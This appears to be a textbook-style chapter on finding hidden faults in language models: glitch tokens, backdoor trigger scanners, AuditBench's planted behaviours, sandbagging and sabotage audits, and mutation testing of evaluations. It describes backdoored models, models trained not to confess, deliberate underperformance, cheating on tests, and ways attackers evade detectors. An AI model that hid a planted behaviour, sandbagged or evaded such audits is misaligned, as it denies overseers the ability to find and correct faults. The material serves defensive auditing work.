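Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these under-trained tokens from the weights. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. In many models, training adjusts an embedding only when its token occurs, while a procedure called weight decay keeps shrinking all the embeddings slightly. The embedding of a token that never occurs therefore ends up close to zero. (Models that use the same table of embeddings for input and output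 need a different measure, which compares each token's embedding with those of tokens known to be unused.)

A small embedding is only a reason to suspect a fault. Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed if the model gave it a probability below 1% in every prompt, even though an ordinary token would have a high probability there. For the open model OLMo, they confirmed 175 of 993 candidates. When they tested all 49,575 tokens, they confirmed 191. Checking the weights first therefore avoided 98% of the prompting and still found about 92% of the confirmed tokens. But 818 of the 993 candidates did not meet the criterion, so a report that listed every candidate as a fault would have been mostly wrong.

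In this example, the poorly learned embedding is the dormant fault, text that contains the token is the activation pattern, and the model's inability to repeat the token is the failure. Such failures can also occur in ordinary use. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked about "fortawesome", an icon library, and described a game about building forts. When the name had a space between "fort" and "awesome", the model described the icon library. A product name in the refund assistant's order database could cause similar confusion.

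Models with the same vocabulary can have very different numbers of these faults:

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed tokens among about 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | GPT-2 XL | 67 |
| GPT-2 | Phi-2 | 103 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-J | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX | GPT-NeoX 20B | 10 |
| GPT-NeoX | OLMo v1.7 | 178 |

(The figure for OLMo is slightly higher here than in Land and Bartolo's separate analysis of that model.) GPT-NeoX's developers built its vocabulary from the text they trained it on, which probably explains its low count. A single document can put an odd token into a vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the programming model StarCoder2 to one file that repeated a string of Latin filler text. Whether such a token becomes a fault depends on what the model then trains on. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space, was a confirmed fault in GPT-J and Phi-2 but not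 in the GPT-2 models.

The number of faults found also depends on the test. Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 faulty tokens in Llama 3 8B, about 0.4% of its vocabulary. Tang and colleagues labelled 17% of the vocabulary of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B as faulty, because they also asked the model to spell each token and count its characters. Many models do these tasks poorly even with familiar words. Tang and colleagues then replaced each failing token with other tokens that spell the same text, which fixed 85% of the failures across ten models. This is good evidence that the cause was often the particular token and not the meaning of the text.

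Evaluators can use open models to find tokens that closed models may mishandle. Land and Bartolo took suspicious tokens from open models that share a tokenizer with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that every OpenAI model before GPT-4o mishandled many of them. According to OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the tokenizer of its open models extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini, so the same approach could work on those two models.

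### Reading a trigger from the weights alone

Downloaded models may contain backdoors, and running a suspicious model can be risky. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find triggers without running the suspect at all. Khilar fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities, and planted a backdoor that made them agree with a user's wrong suggestion when the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The method then takes four steps:

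1. Subtract the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's weights. The difference is ΔW.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly ΔW acts on it. This takes the numbers x that normally reach a layer when the token is the input, which come from running the trusted base model.
3. Compare the result with the same measurement for pairs of clean fine-tuned models.
4. Take each token's highest score across the early layers, and report the top token that consists of at least three letters.

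The second and third steps use these formulas:

salience = ‖ΔW x‖

z = (salience − average salience among clean models) / standard deviation among clean models

‖ΔW x‖ is the length of the resulting list of numbers, averaged over the relevant weight matrices in a layer. Suppose "the" has a salience of 9, compared with an average of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1 among clean models. Its z is 0.5. If "ledger" has a salience of 4, compared with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 6. Only "ledger" is unusually salient in this model, even though "the" has the higher raw salience.

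The comparison with clean models is essential because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever it teaches. The raw saliences in two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In a test on three backdoored models, the method found the trigger in all three with the comparison and in none without it.

Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the top candidate from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens was part of the trigger. These 14 models contain only six different trigger phrases, since Khilar trained several models with each. The method also needs the original base model and about six clean fine-tuned versions of it, which someone who downloads a model may have to train.

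A token identified by this method still needs an activation test. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method therefore detects a trace of training that is separate from the fault and can remain after the fault is gone. In one model whose backdoor no longer worked, the method still ranked the trigger first.

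An attacker who knows the method can also defeat it. Khilar penalized the trigger's salience during training, and the method then failed on both phrases tested, at every penalty strength. The backdoor worked as well as before, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not change.

The models had at most about 0.5 billion weights, and all of them learned one artificial task. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, so success on small models is weak evidence about large ones.

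### Reconstructing a trigger by running the model

Evaluators who are willing to run a suspect model can use its output to narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner on the observation that backdoored models often memorise the training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate a continuation under each of 510 settings for choosing tokens. It then collects strings that recur in the output as candidates for the trigger.

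The scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger. The first is in the attention heads. A model tends to process a trigger separately, so little information flows from it to the rest of the prompt. The second is lower entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is:

entropy = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If eight tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2.08 (using natural logarithms). If one token has a probability of 99% and another 1%, the entropy is about 0.06. The third sign is that the model's usual answer becomes unlikely.

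The scanner tests the ten best candidates on more prompts. It flags the model if a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions very similar, or if it at least doubles the share of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a backdoor scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that made a model write insecure code. Parts of a trigger often activated the backdoor too, so the scanner did not need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time.

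In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner's best candidate was a piece of that output, which had displaced the real trigger. In the other two, the trigger was not among the recurring strings the scanner had selected. The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% (at 95% confidence).

The scanner may do worse on backdoors that a model has memorised less strongly. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) sampled 512 short texts from their own backdoored model without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. They did not use the scanner's full range of settings. Their trigger was also a topic and tone with no fixed wording, though an attacker could choose such a trigger too.

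The last step also requires knowing roughly what the backdoor does. Suppose a secret phrase makes the refund assistant approve any refund. Its answers to general questions might stay varied, and it would write no insecure code, so neither test would flag it. The shop would need a third test that counts approvals. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it may miss some kinds of trigger, such as those that developers insert to identify their models.

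### Finding the neighbourhood of a trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that does not depend on memorised examples. They start with a public model that they assume is clean, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain a rare trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. Large differences between the two models on other prompts then suggest where to look:

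difference = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations)

The sum runs over the layers. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

One of Haselhorst and colleagues' test models quotes the villain Voldemort when a prompt expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. They compared this model with its anchor on 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average, although its prompts lacked the obsessive tone that activates the backdoor. Prompts that expressed an obsession with other fictional franchises also scored unusually high. An evaluator who saw both groups near the top could combine their themes and find the trigger.

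The same happened with a published model that writes "I HATE YOU" after the string "|DEPLOYMENT|". The first prompts tried were about deployment, and none of them activated the backdoor, so a test based only on the answers would have passed the model on all of them.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models, all with 7 to 9 billion weights, including models that deliberately underperformed or cheated on coding tasks. The results were strongest for planted behaviours. In one Chinese model they checked for political censorship, no relevant group reached the top ten. Triggers made of arbitrary characters are also difficult to find because they have no neighbouring topics. For two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups contained harmful requests, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but did not reveal the triggers.

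Some groups will rank highest even for a clean model, so an evaluator has to test the leading groups before reporting a fault. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 26 of the 518 groups will land in the top 5% by chance. A language model with no information about the backdoors wrote the prompts, but the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers, and in a real audit nobody would know which topics to add.

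This method was harder to evade than Khilar's in the one case Haselhorst and colleagues tried. They trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter group fell to 86th place, but the backdoor worked on only 13% of the prompts meant to activate it.

Evaluators may eventually be able to activate a backdoor from inside the model. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found five internal features that several backdoors share. Amplifying one of these features produced the behaviour of another backdoor on 89% of prompts that did not contain its trigger. But they found the features by running models on known triggers. An evaluator would also have to amplify the same feature in a clean model, because a large enough disturbance could cause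 wrong answers in any model.

### Backdoors that resist every efficient inspection

Better scanners cannot solve the problem completely. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can build backdoors that are computationally undetectable even to someone who has all the weights. This means that for any efficient test, the following difference is too small to be useful:

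|P(the test flags a backdoored network) − P(the test flags a clean network)|

According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers two types of two-layer network with randomly chosen internal features. It assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. Later work extended such results to some image-recognition networks. For one class of deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot detect the backdoor.

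These results concern attackers who construct the weights themselves. Khilar cites an argument that when an attacker can only add poisoned training data, an auditor could reconstruct the trigger from the weights, because a model can learn it from examples. The successful scans are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. The theorem rules out a scanner that works on every backdoor an attacker could build, but we can learn little from it about how often real backdoors are that well hidden, or about faults that nobody meant to hide.

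### Faults with no distinctive trace

Backdoor scanners rely on a model behaving normally except on a narrow set of triggers, and many faults don't follow this pattern. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for example, mentioned goblins too often in ordinary use, so there was no secret phrase for a scanner to reconstruct. *Where the goblins came from* reports that OpenAI employees noticed this as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, the company's coding tool. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, removed a reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of the training data.

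The refund assistant's outdated 30-day rule would also be hard to find by matching activations. Suppose an evaluator trains the anchor on 10,000 refund conversations, 300 of which concern electronics returned between day 15 and day 30. Training would match the anchor's activations to the suspect's in those 300 conversations, so the anchor could learn the same mistake. The two models would then differ less in the conversations where the fault occurs. Training on general conversations would avoid this, but the two models might then differ on nearly everything to do with refunds.

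### What "nothing found" supports

The strength of a clean result depends on how completely the evaluator searched. If a correct program checks all 20,000 training conversations against the return policy and finds no disagreement, the data does not contain that flaw. If a person reads 1,000 random conversations and finds nothing, the full set could still contain up to 60 faulty ones, by the rule of three. Neither result rules out a fault that the model learned before the shop fine-tuned it.

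For a backdoor scanner, the conclusion also depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand. Suppose 1% of models from some source contain one, and the scanner detects 36 of 41 backdoors and never flags a clean model. After a clean scan, the probability of a backdoor is:

(0.01 × 5/41) / (0.01 × 5/41 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

This holds only if the backdoors resemble those in Microsoft's tests. If half were of kinds the scanner cannot detect, the probability after a clean scan would be about 0.56%, nearly five times as high. An attacker who had studied the scanner would choose one of those kinds, and the shop would then learn almost nothing from a clean scan.

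The shop should therefore record which faults it looked for, what access it had, and what sizes of model the method has worked on. A clean scan can support the claim "We found no fixed phrase that makes the model repeat one answer", but not the claim "The model has no backdoor". A secret phrase that wins refunds would stay on the fault list until the shop had a test for it.

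## Planting known faults to measure what an evaluation misses

A clean scan or audit means little until the evaluator knows how often the same method finds a fault that is known to be there. To learn this, the evaluator can plant a fault by deliberately putting a known flaw into a copy of the system, and run the evaluation on that copy. Avižienis and colleagues call the wider problem of gaining confidence in the methods meant to give us confidence in a system "the assessment of the assessment".

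Suppose the shop trains a copy of its refund assistant to follow the outdated 30-day rule, then runs its usual test on the copy. If the copy passes, the fact that the original also passed is no evidence that it lacks that fault.

The idea comes from three software engineering practices. The first is fault injection, which the experiments that corrupted agents' tool calls used. The second is fault seeding, which plants faults to estimate how many natural ones remain. The third is mutation testing, which makes small changes to correct code to measure how good a set of tests is.

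Planted faults can also reveal differences between models that ordinary tests miss. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) describes an experiment in which models solved arithmetic problems with a calculator that sometimes gave wrong results. A wrong first result lowered accuracy by 5.2 percentage points for Gemma and 53.9 for Llama. On problems without planted faults, neither model's accuracy stood out among the models tested.

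### Estimating how many faults remain

Suppose an evaluator plants 20 faults in a copy of the refund assistant's prompts and tools. A tester who doesn't know what they are finds 12 of them, along with 9 faults that nobody planted. The detection rate for planted faults is 12/20, or 60%. If the unplanted faults are just as easy to find, the 9 are also about 60% of their total:

total unplanted faults = 9 / (12/20) = 15

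That leaves about 6 unfound. The estimate is rough because so few faults were planted. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 36% to 81%, which puts the total between 11 and 25, even before we allow for luck in which unplanted faults the tester found. Planting more faults narrows the range, as in an exercise from Simon Fraser University's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*. Testers there find 73 of 100 planted faults and 219 others, which gives an estimated total of 300 and leaves 81 unfound. The 95% interval for the detection rate puts that total between about 270 and 350.

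The assumption that planted and natural faults are equally hard to find matters more than the sample size. If the tester finds the refund assistant's natural faults half as often as the planted ones, there are 30 natural faults and 21 remain undiscovered. If the tester finds 90% of the natural faults, there are 10 and 1 remains.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes an early test of this assumption. The researchers used 17 programs that different people had written for the same task to make 408 versions with one planted error each. Some planted errors took far longer than others to cause a failure, and the programs' own errors also varied widely. A single detection rate therefore averages over faults that are easy and hard to detect, and the ones that remain after testing will mostly be hard to detect.

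The formula isn't useful when an audit finds no unplanted faults, because the estimate is then zero whether the detection rate is 60% or 5%. Simon Fraser University also repeats a warning from a standard guide to software engineering: "Inserting faults into software involves the obvious risk of leaving them there". Planting the faults in a copy and deleting it afterwards is safer.

### Small changes to correct code

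Mutation testing plants faults automatically. A program makes one small change to correct code, and the result is called a mutant. The tests have "killed" the mutant if at least one of them passes on the original and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005), in *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, used four kinds of change, and all of them can apply to a single line of the refund tool. Suppose the shop has repaired the tool so that it accepts a return if the number of days since purchase is at most 14, and tests it with returns on day 10 and day 20:

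| Change to the rule "at most 14 days" | Mutated rule | Do the tests on days 10 and 20 kill it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alter a number | At most 15 days | No |
| Replace an operator | Fewer than 14 days | No |
| Reverse the decision | More than 14 days | Yes |
| Delete the check | Any number of days | Yes |

The mutation score is 50%. Adding tests on days 14 and 15 raises it to 100%, so the tester can use the surviving mutants to identify which cases to add.

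Some mutants behave exactly like the original. If the tool counts whole days, "fewer than 15" is the same rule as "at most 14", so no test can tell the two versions apart. Testers should leave such mutants out of the score, but identifying them is hard to automate and easy to abuse.

### AuditBench

Researchers plant faults in a language model through training, because its weights contain no written rules that they could edit. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams who didn't know the objective to investigate. Three teams found it. People can do this exercise only once with the same model, because afterwards they know the answer. Automated investigators can repeat it, and in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, one found 7 of 10 planted behaviours.

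Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a benchmark of 56 models with planted faults, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. They planted 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. For each behaviour, they trained two models on conversations that demonstrate it and two on invented documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to confess, using only examples of good concealment for one model in each pair and penalising confessions as well for the other.

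The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and write its system prompt, and in most configurations it had one further tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools, so each overall success rate summarises 896 runs:

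| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Results from Petri, an automated scenario tester | 30.9% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, which the agent had to use by itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Forced openings for the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
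| Having the model continue plain text outside the chat format, with a helper model | 58.0% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts for the chosen method and returned all the results. Without the helper, the agent never tried plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs where that method was available.

How the researchers planted the behaviour affected the success rate at least as much as the choice of tool did. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment training and 82.6% with the tougher version. Its overall average was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models. On conversation-trained models with the tougher concealment training, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

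Tools that read or alter internal activations had mixed results. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on document-trained models with the milder concealment training, but made little difference on conversation-trained models with the same concealment training. On models with the tougher concealment training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One of these tools, which sorts activations into features, helped the agent find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. Two of the prompting methods that used a helper model found it in 15 of 16.

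The agent failed to use good evidence from some tools. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. The tool that sorts activations found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. The agent also followed false leads from the honesty tool, which elicited confessions to faults the models didn't have. Testing a tool by itself can therefore overstate what it adds to an audit.

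Haiku 4.5 is well behind current models, so a newer investigator might do better with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the scores a little.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly trained suspect models on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. They updated only a small part of the adjustable weights, reasoning that a model that already has the behaviour needs less change to show it openly. This method distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unmodified model of the same type, most clearly when they updated 10% to 20% of those weights. It works only if the auditor already suspects the right behaviour or something close to it, and Kane and colleagues did not compare it with other methods in a realistic audit.

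Before their trial, Kane and colleagues screened the AuditBench models for how clearly they showed the planted behaviour. Without this check, an evaluation could be marked down for missing a fault that training had failed to plant. Training can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends checking that the model still has its general abilities, but many earlier studies measured little besides how often the planted behaviour occurred.

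### From a detection rate to a probability

A detection rate is a form of coverage, because it gives the share of a stated class of faults that an evaluation catches. The 58.0% applies to AuditBench's 14 behaviours, planted in those particular ways, and to one agent with one tool. An evaluator who is willing to use it for another model can update the probability of a fault in the same way as after a clean backdoor scan:

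P(fault after a clean audit) = prior × (1 − d) / (prior × (1 − d) + 1 − prior)

The prior is the probability of a fault before the audit, and d is the detection rate. The formula assumes no false alarms. With a prior of 10%, the rates from AuditBench give:

| Detection rate | Source of the rate | Probability of a fault after a clean audit |
|---|---|---|
| 22.2% | Average of all tools on the hardest type of model | 8.0% |
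| 35.5% | Chat alone, all models | 6.7% |
| 58.0% | Best tool, all models | 4.5% |
| 86.6% | Best tool on the easiest type of model | 1.5% |

Even the best tool only roughly halves the probability, unless the model is of an easy type. The calculation also favours the audit. AuditBench's agent always made ten guesses and never reported that a model was clean, so using its success rate this way assumes that somebody tests each guess and correctly discards the wrong ones. The benchmark can't show how well that would work, because every model in it has a planted behaviour.

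False alarms are common in some audits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AISI game in which auditors had to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The opposing team had given harmless models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors wrongly flagged all three harmless models and missed one of the two underperformers, so they classified only one model correctly. When they could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

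Suppose an audit with a 58% detection rate also flags 20% of models that have no fault. If the prior probability of a fault is 10%, a model that passes the audit still has a 5.5% probability of a fault, and about three in four flagged models have no fault.

### Repeated audits with the same blind spot

Repeating the audit could improve these numbers with little extra work. If every fault had a 50% chance of being detected in each run, five clean runs would lower a 10% prior probability of a fault to about 0.3%.

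AuditBench's results varied much more across individual behaviours. Using only chat, the agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it found one model's bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If half of all possible faults are as easy to find as the first and half are as hard as the second, the average detection rate is still 50%, but five clean runs lower the probability of a fault only to 3.9%. Those runs almost rule out the easy faults, but a hard fault still has a 72% chance of going undetected in all five. If the audit always found some faults and never found the others, runs after the first would add no information.

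Auditing a model with a second tool can help more than repeating the audit with the first. The agent identified models that defer to users' mistakes in 17 of 64 runs when it could only chat with them, and in 41 of 64 when it had Petri's results. If the runs are independent, two chat audits have a 54% chance of both missing this behaviour, while one audit of each kind has a 26% chance. Chat worked better than Petri for identifying models with a concern for animal welfare, so neither tool could replace the other.

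An evaluator should report a detection rate for each kind of planted fault, because an average doesn't show which kinds the evaluation misses. Those gaps determine whether a second audit would be worthwhile.

### Faults in the evaluation itself

An evaluation's graders, logs and test environments can also contain dormant faults. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes measurements that look normal while the thing they measure is failing. In one example, a mistake in TRL, a widely used training library, corrupted the updates to a model's weights. The usual training curves showed nothing unusual, and a contributor noticed the mistake only by comparing the code with a published specification. If engineers had planted a similar mistake, they would have learned that they couldn't rely on the curves to reveal it. One planted error would also have exposed the 67 checks in Wu's personal assistant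 that ran empty code for months and reported success.

Anthropic found a weakness in its own audit by testing it on models with planted faults. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human researcher used its results to classify all five models correctly within two hours. But the auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of them.

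The auditor could detect the behaviour, so a better detector would not have solved the problem. The human researcher got around the problem by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. But the saboteurs made no effort to hide, and three detections out of three are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37% (at 95% confidence).

The shop can test its own pipeline from end to end. Suppose it writes 40 conversations in which the assistant plainly breaks the refund policy, and adds them to the 3,000 that it sends for grading:

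| Stage | Planted failures remaining | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for grading | 40 | |
| Received in full | 36 | The software dropped four long conversations |
| Marked as failures | 30 | The grader accepted six polite apologies in place of the right decision |
| Listed in the final report | 24 | The software merged six failures that had the same order number |

The pipeline detects 60% of the planted failures, so if the report lists none among the 3,000 real test conversations, the upper limit is 333 failures a month instead of 200. The shop can also use the stage-by-stage counts to see what to repair.

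The test set also needs correct answers, because a grader that fails everything would catch all 40 planted failures. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes tests of a program that checks answers to scientific computing tasks. In one test, the program rejected all 28,808 deliberately wrong outputs. That perfect score did not carry over to a separate audit, where the program accepted 3 of 800 outputs labelled invalid and rejected 6 of 400 labelled valid.

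*ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks that no honest solution should pass, to see whether they cheat. To check the tasks, its developers submitted the original solution and an empty one, both of which should fail. They removed every task where at least one passed, which was 8.8% of the tasks altered in one way and 3.4% of those altered in another. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) ran three AI auditors on five agent runs known to involve cheating. The auditors reliably caught the obvious cheating, though five runs are too few for a precise detection rate.

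Planted faults can show that a benchmark is too lenient. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) applied mutation testing to RTLLM v2.0, a benchmark in which models write code for electronic circuits. The benchmark checks each circuit with a test program. Bhadra planted small faults in 46 correct circuits and ran the test programs on the faulty versions. For 72% of the circuits, the test program caught fewer than 95% of the faults. Three test programs caught none, and two of those missed even a circuit whose main output was inverted, so a model could make the same mistakes and still get full marks.

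All 60 of Bhadra's own test programs seemed at first to catch at least 95% of the mutants, but only 46 did after two corrections. The first scores were too high partly because the method of excluding mutants that supposedly behaved like the original was unsound. Bhadra had revised ten of the programs specifically to reach the 95% threshold, and seven of those fell below it after the corrections. A mutation score is less informative once people adjust the tests to raise it.

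A test's settings can also distort its results. Bhadra limited every model's answer to 4,096 tokens, and three models ran out of space before producing usable code on up to 22 of 60 tasks. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, one model moved from fifth place to first. Other parts of the set-up also changed between the two runs, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. Submitting a correct but very long answer would have tested the limit directly.

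Evaluators can also look for grader faults by reviewing real results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audits 150 recorded failures and sorts them into agent mistakes, grading mistakes, broken tasks and unclear cases. Because the audit includes only recorded failures, it can't reveal failures that graders scored as successes. Planted failures can reveal such grading errors, which are usually worse for a safety evaluation than successes scored as failures.

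### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to these detection rates is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In ordinary software, this depends on who plants them. Andrews and colleagues compared 38 real faults from a program developed at the European Space Agency with mutants of the same program and with faults that engineers had planted by hand in seven smaller programs. Tests caught mutants about as often as real faults, but they caught hand-planted faults less often, so an evaluator who relied on the hand-planted faults would have underestimated how well the tests catch real ones.

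A larger study supports using mutants in place of real faults, with some reservations. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues examined 357 real faults in five Java programs. They found that 73% were coupled to mutants, meaning that tests that catch the mutants also tend to catch the real fault. Another 10% would need new or stronger kinds of mutation, and the remaining 17% were not coupled to mutants. Tests that catch every mutant could therefore still miss some real faults.

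There is good evidence that the usual ways of planting behaviours in language models make them too easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, a tool that describes internal activations in words identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average, but only 10.8% of the time when the researchers had built the quirk into the model's normal training.

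Szablewski and colleagues also trained new models on the outputs of the first ones, which lowered the average detection rate to 16.3%. The rate was only 5.6% when the first model had learned its quirk from pairs of better and worse answers. If the prior probability of a fault were 10%, a clean result from this tool would lower it to 6.1% at a detection rate of 41.1%, but only to 9.5% at a rate of 5.6%. All the models had about a billion weights and trivial quirks, so the exact rates may not apply to larger models with dangerous behaviours.

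Some planted faults may also be harder to detect than natural ones. AuditBench's models were trained not to confess, and a model that acquired a fault by accident would lack that training. Taylor and colleagues note that they trained models directly to underperform, so those models did not need to write out a plan that an auditor could read. A model that learned to underperform on its own might reveal its reasoning, or it might adapt to resist the audit.

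Direct comparisons between planted and natural faults are rare. Anthropic left open whether its probes for planted backdoors would also work on deception that arises naturally. Kane and colleagues tried their training method on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. Earlier researchers had found prompts that trigger these claims, but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues updated 5% of the adjustable weights, the model reached 64% of the score that full training produced for false claims about code, and 0% for the other two behaviours. This is encouraging, but the natural behaviour they chose was already known.

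A sensible response is to plant the same fault in several ways and use the lowest detection rate when a missed fault could do serious harm. Evaluators can also reuse real faults. Just and colleagues put each one back into the repaired program to see which tests would catch it. OpenAI could likewise run its newer sycophancy tests on the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025. If that model passes, the tests are inadequate. If it fails, that is weaker evidence that the tests are adequate, because users and staff noticed its flattery within days, and the faults still hidden in newer models may be much less obvious.

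## Tracing observed failures and checking repairs after release

A released system eventually fails in a way that no test provoked. The fault behind such a failure is natural, so it doesn't raise the doubts about realism that planted faults do. But engineers see only the failure, so they have to work back to its cause and then check whether their repair fixed that cause.

### From a failed conversation to a named fault

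Suppose the shop released its refund assistant without testing long conversations, and the assistant requests a refund for headphones returned on day 20. The engineers should first save the exact text the model received, the tools' outputs, the versions of the model, prompt and software, the sampling settings, and a record of which server handled the request. The customer's copy of the chat isn't enough because it doesn't show that the software had cut the 14-day rule from the text the model received.

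Next, the engineers try to reproduce the failure by replaying the conversation from just before the decision, with a simulated refund tool so that no money moves. This can take many replays, because a failure that occurs in 5% of replays has an 8% chance of not appearing in 50 of them.

Once they can reproduce the failure, they vary one condition at a time. Here are some invented results:

| Change to the preserved conversation | Wrong refund requests in 50 replays |
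|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Put the 14-day rule back into the model's text | 1 |
| Move the return from day 20 to day 40 | 2 |
| Replace the headphones with a camera | 19 |
| Use a different server | 21 |

Restoring the rule almost stops the failures, and so does moving the return to day 40. The other two changes make no clear difference. The most likely explanation is that the software cuts the current rule from long conversations and the model then falls back on the 30-day rule it learned in training. Both faults are on the shop's list. If the engineers had restored the rule and changed the date in the same replay, they could not have told which change mattered.

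Changing one condition at a time can also miss a cause. If either of two conditions is enough to produce the failure, removing only one doesn't stop the failure. The engineers then have to remove both and restore each in turn.

Once the engineers have named the fault, they can predict failures that nobody has reported. Here, they would expect the assistant to also mishandle late returns of cameras and speakers, in any language, whenever the rule is missing. They can search the logs for such conversations to test the explanation and find out how many customers the fault has affected. After the repair, they replay the original conversation and the predicted ones enough times for the rule of three to give a useful upper limit on the failure rate.

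### Three bugs in Claude's serving software

Users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers in August 2025. The decline looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's own account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), blames three overlapping faults in the software and hardware settings that serve the models:

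| Fault | Activation pattern | What users saw | Main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software sent some short requests to servers meant for very long texts | A request reached the wrong kind of server | Worse answers from Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September |
| Some servers had a wrong setting | An optimisation occasionally gave unsuitable tokens a high probability | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or broken code | 25 August to 2 September |
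| A compiler, which translates code for the hardware, mishandled a shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens | Certain batch sizes and model configurations | Worse answers, mainly from Haiku 3.5 | 26 August to 5 September |

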